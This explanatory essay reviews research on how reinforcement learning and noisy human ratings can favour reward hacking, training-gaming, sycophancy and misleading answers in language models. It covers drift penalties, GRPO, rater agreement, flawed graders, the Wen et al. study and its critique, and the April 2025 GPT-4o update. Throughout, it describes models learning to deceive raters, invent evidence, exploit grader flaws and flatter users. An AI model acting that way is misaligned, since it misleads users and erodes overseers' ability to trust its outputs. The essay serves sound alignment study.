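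Those results come from exact average updates. When Geodesic instead simulated training on small samples, runs from the same starting point had different outcomes. Some starting points that led to honesty in the exact calculation sometimes led to cheating, because the model happened to sample a few cheats early on. Geodesic's model has one task and three possible actions, and the group presents it as a source of intuitions, not as evidence about language models.

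### The limit set by a drift penalty

More training does not always remove slack, because RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how common a strategy can become.

Let p₀ be the starting probability of training-gaming and B the strength of the penalty. If the two strategies themselves stay the same and only their probabilities change, training maximizes

p × D − B × [p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

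The honest strategy's reward is a constant, so it can drop out. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. At the maximum, a slight increase in p adds exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty, which means that

D = B × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))].

The difference in brackets is the total change in log-odds. It equals D/B, so training multiplies the starting odds by exp(D/B) and then stops.

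With B = 0.05, an advantage of 0.2 multiplies a strategy's odds by about 55. A strategy that starts at 1% ends up at about 36%, but one that starts at 0.01% reaches only about 0.5%. An average advantage of 0.0045 multiplies the odds by about 1.09, which takes a strategy from 1% to just under 1.1%. To get from 0.01% to 50%, a strategy would need an advantage of about 0.46.

The limit is sensitive to the penalty, B. Halving B to 0.025 squares both multipliers, raising the first from about 55 to nearly 3,000 and the second from 1.09 to only 1.20. Without the penalty there is no limit, and the outcome again depends on how long developers train.

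### One general disposition or many habits

One training run could make misleading habits common while barely changing the model's general disposition to seek reward. If training can adjust behaviour separately in each context, it can multiply the odds of misleading answers in the worked example's conflict episodes by about 55. Counting the attempts that raters catch lowers the expected gain to 0.13 and the multiplier to about 13. The general disposition affects every episode, so its advantage is the average across all episodes, 0.0045, and its multiplier is 1.09.

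That comparison assumes that the general disposition affects all of the model's outputs, for example because the model writes a few lines about its grader before each answer, so the drift penalty applies in every episode. If a reward-seeker and an honest model produce identical outputs on ordinary prompts, the penalty applies only in the 5% of episodes where they differ. The average penalty then falls to a twentieth of its previous value, and the multiplier becomes exp(0.0045/0.0025), or about 6. A disposition that rarely changes the model's outputs can therefore grow more under a drift penalty than one that changes every answer.

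Limited training time doesn't favour habits to the same extent. A habit of misleading raters gets practice only in conflict episodes, so its advantage averaged over all of training is 0.0065, not much more than the general disposition's 0.0045. If there are many unrelated kinds of conflict and each requires a separate habit, each habit gets only a small part of that practice, while a general disposition can gain from every kind of conflict.

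The general disposition may also start out much rarer than the habits. Suppose each habit starts at 1%, the disposition starts at 1 in 10,000, and conflict episodes divide evenly among the different kinds of conflict. Under a plain policy gradient, the disposition reaches one half before the habits do only if there are more than about 134 kinds. If log-odds rise by a × D, about three kinds are enough, so the answer depends heavily on which learning rule is closer to the truth. The calculation also compares each strategy only with honesty. In practice, any habit the model has already learned would leave less reward for a general disposition to gain.

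A drift penalty may also affect how a model learns to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tests whether models that learn reward hacks become misaligned more broadly. With a high penalty, the models' written reasoning more often failed to reflect what they were doing. The researchers suggest that these models may have memorized the hack more, which might explain why the misalignment spread less. This hypothesis fits the idea that a strong penalty favours local habits, but the researchers did not test it directly.

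### A toy model of when reward-seeking wins

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, offers a more detailed account of how varied training could favour a general motive. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. If p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, the average reward in one environment is

p × S + (1 − p) × L,

where S is the average reward when the model reasons about reward and L is the average reward when it doesn't. The essay calls S the reward-seeking skill, L the local skill and S − L the skill gap. An environment here is a type of training task, together with its grader.

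Training changes p, S and L together. Reward-seeking becomes more common while the skill gap is positive. The model practices each skill in proportion to how often it uses that way of working, and a parameter called learnability sets how fast the skill improves with practice. Both skills can eventually reach the same maximum reward, so the skill gap can close, and then p stops rising.

Reward-seeking competes with the local skill, but it starts out rare, so the local skill gets almost all the practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win if it starts with a skill advantage and the local skill doesn't improve too fast. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough to pull ahead.

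With many environments, progress in one can carry over to others. The model has separate transfer rates for the tendency to reason about reward, the reward-seeking skill and the local skills. Suppose practice in one environment gives 10% of its benefit to every other. With 101 similar environments training together, learning in each is 11 times as fast as it would be alone. A local skill that doesn't transfer gets no such boost. Understanding what a grader rewards might help on many tasks, while a trick for one coding test might help only on that test.

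Critical diversity is the essay's term for the number of environments above which reward-seeking wins. In the essay's main example, reward-seeking has an initial skill gap and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the higher the critical diversity. This relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the critical diversity by about the same factor.

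The essay then simulates up to 10,000 environments with different starting skills and learning speeds, and with weaker transfer between environments that are less alike. Reward-seeking still becomes more likely as diversity increases, provided it helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. Only the slope of this relationship is informative, because the essay rescales each simulation to keep the critical numbers in a convenient range.

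Several assumptions drive these results:

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't | Real reasoning may mix several motives |
| Both ways of working can reach the maximum reward | Reward-seeking has to spread before local skills catch up |
| Neither skill helps the other | If local skill also improved reward-seeking attempts, reward-seeking would win more easily |
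| Transfer from different environments adds up | Large numbers of environments can have a very large effect |
| Training covers all environments at once and continues until learning levels off | The results don't directly describe a run that stops early |
| Reasoning about reward costs nothing extra | A penalty on long reasoning could favour local habits |

The essay calls several of these assumptions unrealistic. It proposes testing the model on small language models, where researchers could set the skill gap and the initial frequency of reward-seeking by fine-tuning. They could then train on one environment, followed by several, and measure how much each skill transfers. The essay describes existing large training runs as hopeless for this purpose because nobody could examine each assumption separately.

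Commenters raised further objections. One wanted the model to include how hard skills are to acquire. If reward-seeking replaced many hard-to-learn local skills, it should win even from a very rare start, but if it needed all the same local skills to work, developing those skills further would be easier. Another praised the idea of learnability but thought it quite plausible that context-specific motives would make the best strategies easier to find and learn. A third objection was that other skills are general too. Arithmetic, for example, transfers widely but has nothing to do with reward, so varied training could instead produce better general problem-solving.

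A longer exchange concerned what counts as reward-seeking in the model. The essay's author distinguished taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process in order to earn it. By that definition, a reward-seeker could behave well if it asked what a good grader would want. A commenter objected that this conflated two questions, whether an AI plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. An AI could plan carefully to exploit a fixed scoring rule without trying to change how it is scored.

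### When several motives earn the same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model makes fewer assumptions about how training unfolds. In this model, a motive produces actions, those actions affect reward, and reward affects how much influence the motive has on the finished model. Training favours a motive to the extent that the actions it produces increase that influence.

If a model that wants reward for its own sake, a schemer and a well-tuned kludge all take the same actions in training, D is zero between any two of them. Training then preserves the proportions of whatever mixture of these motives the model starts with. Under the simpler rule, their log-odds rise by a × 0, and with a drift penalty, their odds are multiplied by exp(0), which is 1.

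A plain policy gradient enlarges the initial differences. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two policies tie for the highest reward and some other policy earns less, the ratio of the more common policy to the less common one keeps growing. For example, suppose two motives both always earn a reward of 1, one starting at 2% and the other at 1%, while everything else the model does earns nothing. By the time the model succeeds in half its attempts, the first motive is about six times as common as the second. When it succeeds in 99%, the first is about 50 times as common.

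Training performance would not show which motive had prevailed. In one of Geodesic's simulations, an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking lead to equal reward on training tasks but different behavior elsewhere. Three runs with different initial mixtures of the two have identical performance curves in training, but only the run that starts with more aligned thinking produces good behavior on new tasks. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that adding more varied tasks may not be enough to remove reward-seeking, because a competent reward-seeker can score as well on them as an aligned model.

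Simplicity, like a model's initial tendencies, could decide between policies that earn similar reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that learning can favour a simpler policy even when a more complex one earns slightly more reward. In its experiment, an agent moves through qualitatively different policies during training. The best policy is to seek out a piece of cheese, but an agent taken from an early checkpoint would have a different aim. A preference for simplicity could make honesty more or less likely, depending on which motive is simpler for the model to represent.

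If reward does not determine which motive a model learns, developers may be able to influence this before and during reinforcement learning. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes guiding the reasons for which a model takes highly rewarded actions, without blocking the actions. On the calculations above, this should work best when an aligned motive is already common and earns as much reward as other motives. If training-gaming earns more, making the aligned motive common at the start delays training-gaming, and the length of the delay depends on D, the learning rule and the strength of any drift penalty.

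## What noise in human ratings hides and what it does not

Two people often rate the same answer differently. This noise makes a small reward advantage hard for researchers to measure, but it hinders training less, because training adds up many small updates without anyone having to confirm that each one is right.

### How often raters agree

The first RLHF projects checked how often two people preferred the same answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers picked the best of four outputs. Two labelers agreed 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% by chance. With two answers, chance agreement is 50%. Labelers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*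 (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data and 77.3% among labelers who did not.

Raters agree less often when the two answers are alike. In the summarization project, researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, which set a model's summary against a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. The second kind is closer to the comparisons that matter later in training. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%.

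More recent figures are similar. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, found that human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 prompts with two answers each, while language models doing the same job agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently each person rated similar prompts, counting a conflict when that person's scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Some of the conflicts may reflect real differences between the prompts.

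Raters can also disagree without anyone making an error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement to ambiguous questions and to differences in people's values. If half of all raters want blunt advice and half want gentle advice, hiring more raters would show the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

A rough calculation converts agreement between raters into accuracy. If each rater independently picks the better answer with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 72% then implies that q is about 83%. A majority of three such raters would be right about 92% of the time and would agree with a fourth about 78% of the time. In a similar test in the summarization project, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, so much of the disagreement there behaved like independent error. But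 the calculation can't detect a bias that labelers and researchers share, because falling for the same trick makes them agree more often.

### How many comparisons reveal a small advantage

Suppose the training-gaming answer wins 52% of its comparisons with the honest answer. Over n independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.5/√n. The excess over 50% equals two standard errors when

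0.02 = 2 × 0.5/√n,

which gives n = 2,500. Even a study of that size would have only about an even chance of observing an excess of two standard errors. For an 80% chance, it would need about 5,000 comparisons.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for reward models, the difference in reward is the log-odds of winning, so a 52% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. Near 50%, each 0.01 of reward adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the win rate. Halving a small reward difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it.

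| Win rate | Bradley–Terry reward difference | Comparisons until the excess equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 100 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 400 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 2,500 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 10,000 |
| 50.5% | 0.02 | 40,000 |

Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed maximum, so comparing them with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 requires an assumption. Suppose the whole scale is worth four Bradley–Terry points, which means the best possible answer beats the worst 98% of the time. A misleading answer that gains 0.2 on the scale then beats the honest one about 69% of the time, and about 28 comparisons are enough to detect the difference. But suppose researchers sample training prompts at random, only 5% of them are conflict episodes, and the two policies tie on the rest. The overall win rate is then about 50.95%, and researchers would need about 11,000 comparisons. Noise can easily hide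 a large advantage in a few episodes if researchers look only at the average.

Random rating errors make a small advantage harder to detect but don't remove it. If a tenth of ratings are reversed at random, a misleading answer that would have won 52% of comparisons still wins 51.6%, and the number of comparisons needed to detect its advantage rises from 2,500 to about 3,900.

### Why random errors slow learning without reversing it

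A difference in reward can affect training even if it is too small to be statistically significant in the ratings. In a policy gradient without normalization, the update from each answer is proportional to its advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this formula for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out one step of the original. If a rating equals the true reward plus an error that averages zero for every answer, the error makes individual updates vary but does not change the expected update.

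With enough ratings, even a small reward advantage exceeds the random errors in the ratings. Suppose one kind of answer earns 0.01 more and each rating has a random error of about 0.2. Over n ratings, the advantage adds up to about 0.01n, while the errors partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.2√n. The two are equal after 400 ratings, and after 10,000 the advantage is five times as large. In a short run, random errors could still push the model toward the answer that earns less, which is one form of slack.

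Errors in pass-or-fail grading don't average zero, because a grader can only overrate a wrong answer and underrate a right one. They shrink the gap between the two. If the grader passes a fraction FP of bad answers and fails a fraction FN of good ones, the expected gap becomes

J = 1 − FP − FN

times its true size. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in a simplified model of GRPO, the sign of J decides the direction of learning. Good answers take over if J is positive, nothing systematic happens if it is zero, and bad answers take over if it is negative. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted grades, accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

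Human raters appear to be well above the accuracy needed for learning to work. A rater who picks the better answer 83% of the time has J = 0.66. The training-time formulas make time inversely proportional to the reward advantage, so this lengthens training by about half. The delay can be worse towards the end of a run. In Rad and colleagues' model, once few bad answers remain, quadrupling the training time cuts their share by a factor of about 16 if the grader never fails a good answer, but only by a factor of about 4 if it sometimes does.

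In RLHF, the reward model removes much of the noise in human ratings before reinforcement learning begins. It pools ratings of many similar answers, so one rater's careless click has little effect on the score. For example, averaging 400 independent ratings with errors of 0.2 leaves an error of about 0.01. However, the reward model applies the remaining error in the same way every time. If raters happened to favour a certain phrase in the few comparisons where it appeared, the model in training can score higher by repeatedly using that phrase.

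Bias that raters share remains after averaging and changes the expected policy-gradient update. A shared preference for agreement, like the one Shapira and colleagues found in reward models, has this effect because its mean is not zero.

### How GRPO can magnify a tiny advantage

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model produces eight answers to one prompt. Seven score 0.80 and one scores 0.81. The average is 0.80125, so the best answer is 0.00875 above it. The standard deviation, using the formula for a full population that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies to such groups, is

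0.01 × √(1/8 × 7/8) ≈ 0.0033.

Dividing 0.00875 by this gives an advantage of about 2.65. The other seven answers each get about −0.38. If the best answer had scored 0.8001 or 1.00, its advantage would still have been 2.65, because the difference cancels out of the division. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which matters only when the spread is extremely small.)

If the ratings also have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the group's spread becomes about 0.2, and the same 0.01 advantage is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. It still pushes in the same direction on average, but roughly fifty times less strongly, and the errors dominate each update. Noise-free graders can therefore magnify tiny advantages that would have little effect under noisy human ratings. Reward models and programs that run fixed tests can both do this, because they give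 an unchanged answer the same score every time.

A small extra reward is magnified only when the answers would otherwise score nearly the same. If ordinary differences in quality already give the group's rewards a standard deviation of 0.1, an extra 0.01 is only a tenth of a standard deviation. A slightly misleading sentence should therefore gain most on prompts that the model already answers well every time.

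GRPO also magnifies differences unrelated to honesty. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of three answers, one scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Their advantages are practically the same after GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. In the paper's experiment, leaving out this division led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation task in which each prompt has choices from 40 people. If a single list in a group matches an item that one person chose, that match can count as much as a match with an item all 40 chose. The paper treats this as a worst case.

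The division also magnifies noise when a group's rewards are close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error in GRPO's update for a prompt. Other things equal, this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division when training with a Bradley–Terry reward model raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions judged by another model, from 57% to 61%. The division made little difference when mathematics was graded exactly as right or wrong. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) leaves the division out of its experiments on bluffing because the division moves the threshold at which training favours bluffing. Those experiments include a control with random rewards.

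### How much noise training tolerates

Most recent experiments corrupt the grades for mathematics or programming, where researchers can still measure true performance. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers. This multiplies the expected advantage by 1 − 2p, so 40% of the signal remains at 30% noise. The trained model nevertheless scored within about one percentage point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20%, and two points below it at 30%. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% noise the data are compatible with a loss of almost three points.

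Errors that affect answers individually look more like human rating noise, and they lowered scores more. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group reversals. They ran the individual reversals only twice. Individual reversals may do more harm partly because reversing a whole group leaves its spread unchanged, while reversing one answer can change the spread and so the advantages of all the others.

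Tolerance of noise also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors. In one of them, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed. For *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most combinations of model and subject tolerated 30% wrong labels. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50%. Llama's training reward stayed almost the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the answer key.

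Some reports that training tolerates extreme label noise rested on labels that weren't all wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a dataset of supposedly incorrect mathematics answers and found that about 16% were correct. After they removed those, a model trained on entirely wrong labels scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on clean labels. Training on random answers left the model worse than it started. They also corrected 600 database-query tasks, 62% of which had contained human errors, and found that training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

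Even purely random rewards can raise a model's test scores. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. Some researchers attribute them to a feature of the algorithm that amplifies reasoning habits the model already has, and others to the model having seen the test questions before. A model that improves under noisy rewards therefore may not have learned from whatever correct signal remains in them.

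### When errors have a pattern

The clearest comparison of random and systematic errors comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums with decimals, using a perfect grader to which they added one error at a time. Some errors were random, while others gave full marks to any answer containing a particular word.

| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, final accuracy | OLMo3-7B, final accuracy |
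|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

"Certainly" did less harm than "python" because the models put it at the start of otherwise sensible solutions, whereas they included "python" by writing imitation code and making up its output. The error rate before training poorly predicted the outcome, since a grader that rarely erred at first could still cause a collapse once the model learned to trigger the error.

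Models did not always learn to exploit a reliable reward for bad answers, either. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-token phrases. When they rewarded "reason step by", which appeared in about 13% of the model's first answers, the model ended up getting 2% of sums right. When they rewarded "let me verify", which appeared in about 6%, it ended up getting 89% right, and the phrase became rarer. At the start, answers with either phrase were less accurate than average. Training probably reinforced correct solutions before the rarer phrase could spread. Likewise, when "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it. A model that can learn to solve most of the problems honestly earns more reward that way than from a trick that works half the time.

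*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) argues that a wrong label in an answer key can mislead training only if the model sometimes produces the answer that the label rewards. Otherwise, the label just wastes data.

Graders with unplanned flaws can do less harm than these deliberately flawed ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. The tests still separated good programs from bad ones on average, and the share of faulty programs that passed did not grow during training. But close to half of the reward that leaked through in this way went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that an audit could identify in advance. A grader can therefore work well on average and still reliably reward bad work on particular tasks.

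These experiments are better evidence about the direction of learning than about small advantages. A right answer usually earned full reward and a wrong one earned nothing, a gap 100 times as large as an advantage of 0.01. A model can learn arithmetic from ratings with 20% random errors, but we can't tell from this whether a run of the same length would pick up such a small advantage.

### Whether varied raters cancel each other's errors

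One proposed remedy is to use raters with different backgrounds, so that one group's mistakes offset another's. Cotra replies that flattery works on nearly everyone, which limits how much this can help.

Suppose half the raters add 0.2 to an answer's score because it leans towards their politics, and the other half subtract 0.2. On average, the slant earns nothing. If all the raters also add 0.02 for flattery, a flattering answer still earns an extra 0.02 on average, however many raters the developers hire.

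Statistics sets a similar limit on the value of additional raters. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, then n raters reduce error only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of raters is worth no more than ten. Language models that act as judges seem to be much more alike than that. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried the weight of about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Adding further judges of the same kind would never raise the total above 2.3.

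Cancellation also requires that the model can't tell who will judge an answer. In the political example, a model that guesses the rater's side correctly 80% of the time, and slants each answer to match, gains 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average. The wording of a question may reveal its author's politics, and in many products the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Developers could reduce this gain by sending each answer to a randomly chosen rater who had no part in the conversation, though the model could still gain by flattering that rater's likely tastes.

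## How much human raters reward misleading answers

Few researchers have measured how much flattery raises the ratings real people give a model. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, and concluded that this research did not evaluate how people perceive sycophantic answers. The studies that do use human ratings have found results ranging from a preference for honesty to a gain of about a quarter of the reward scale.

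### Raters' taste for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the preference in existing data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers, each with the better answer marked by a person, from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people preferred an answer. The features predicted 71.3% of the human choices held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model fitted to the same data did.

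No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. An answer that differed only in agreeing more would therefore win at most about 56% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24, or 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale if the full scale spans four Bradley–Terry points. A misleading answer would gain less, because it would also lose the reward raters give for truthfulness.

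Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 common misconceptions, such as that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. They told a model to write a subtly deceptive paragraph supporting each one, and used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowd workers then compared that paragraph with a truthful answer that explained the mistake. The workers could not look anything up, and they were not the users who had stated the misconception. They usually preferred the truthful answer, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

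How often the deceptive answer wins depends heavily on the quality of the honest one. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the deceptive paragraph higher 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right." When the truthful answer explained the error, it usually scored higher, and even on the hardest misconceptions the deceptive paragraph won only 45% of the time. An honest policy can give such explanations, so the 95% figure is a poor measure of how much extra reward a policy earns by misleading.

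Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used a reward model to choose the best of several answers from an ordinary model. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on those where correcting answers had.

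Averages over such prompts can hide a reward for misleading people selectively. Suppose, for illustration, that agreement raises reward by 0.1 on 35% of prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest. A model that always agrees averages 0.03 less reward than an honest one, but a model that agrees only where agreement raises reward averages 0.035 more. This selectivity might come from reasoning about raters. It might also come from habits tied to particular topics, since choosing by score alone was enough to separate the prompts in Shapira and colleagues' experiment.

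### When raters have little time to check

On harder tasks, raters may approve a wrong answer because they cannot check it in time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, each had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

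For each task, the raters judged answers to 250 questions from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. They approved more of the answers from after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Task and source of reward in training | Rise in approval, all answers | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
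| Reading, reward model fitted to general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both times, about 100 for each comparison. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual raters, so a few gullible raters don't explain the change. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Students who could not follow the code relied on running tests, which faulty programs often passed.

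If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, training raised the reward for a wrong answer by 0.18 to 0.24. Both answers being compared are wrong, so this figure measures how much more reward a persuasive error gets than a clumsy one. An honest model would admit when it did not know the answer, but the raters never saw such an admission. Wen and colleagues came closer to an honest comparison when they trained models on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, their arguments were unconvincing and often left raters unsure.

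Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code and found serious problems with the training, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The software had cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model did not see the passage at all. So the model in training could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could only judge whether an argument sounded good. Some programming problems were also cut short. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, but Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper did not mention it.

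Chandna and colleagues then retrained the reading model with full passages, a newer base model and written reasoning before each answer, using the reward model fitted to general chat preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward without improving at the task. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain with the other two sources of reward.

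The missing text undermines the study's evidence about f, the share of conflict episodes, more than its evidence about what raters reward. The raters had the whole passage and approved the later wrong answers more often. But the model could seldom find the right answer, so it could raise its reward only by arguing better, and training turned far more questions into conflict episodes than a sound setup would have. Chandna and colleagues also think the faults probably inflated the reported effects, because the model had little to learn except persuasion.

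### People who rate their own conversations

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from people who did not write the prompt, because a user with a false belief may favour answers that agree with it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined being the user in a dispute and read a single reply that either supported the user's behaviour or questioned it. The researchers took the disputes from a Reddit forum, choosing ones where forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong but GPT-4o suggested otherwise. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

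In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 points for the imagined disputes (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97) and 0.46 points for the live conversations (0.27 to 0.66). Participants who received sycophantic replies also trusted the model more, were more willing to use it again, and felt more certain that they had been in the right. The ratings from the live conversations are closer to those a product collects through its feedback button, but nobody could establish who was right in those conflicts, so some of the supportive replies may have been accurate.

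Ordinary chatbots may already get most of this gain. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were told to be mildly and strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version. Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions for up to seven exchanges per discussion.

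People rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 0.64 points lower than with the default on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90). They also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default, and the strongly sycophantic one scored about 0.12 points lower on satisfaction after adjustment. If a model already flatters users by default, more flattery may therefore do little to raise its ratings, at least in conversations like these.

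The instructions changed both the model's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain could not tell which change lowered satisfaction. The policy questions also had no correct answers. The drop in satisfaction is therefore an uncertain estimate of how much honesty itself lowers satisfaction, since an honest model could disagree more warmly.

Some evidence suggests that people rate warm replies highest when they don't flatter. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged replies to personal and work conflicts, and the replies ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They rated neutral or affirmative replies higher in quality than critical or sycophantic ones. The drop for sycophantic replies seemed smaller in some personal disputes about relationships. Cheng and colleagues compared only two kinds of reply, so they could not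 have detected higher ratings for replies in the middle of the range.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how user ratings can affect a real training run. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

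OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before release, most automated evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results from users and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

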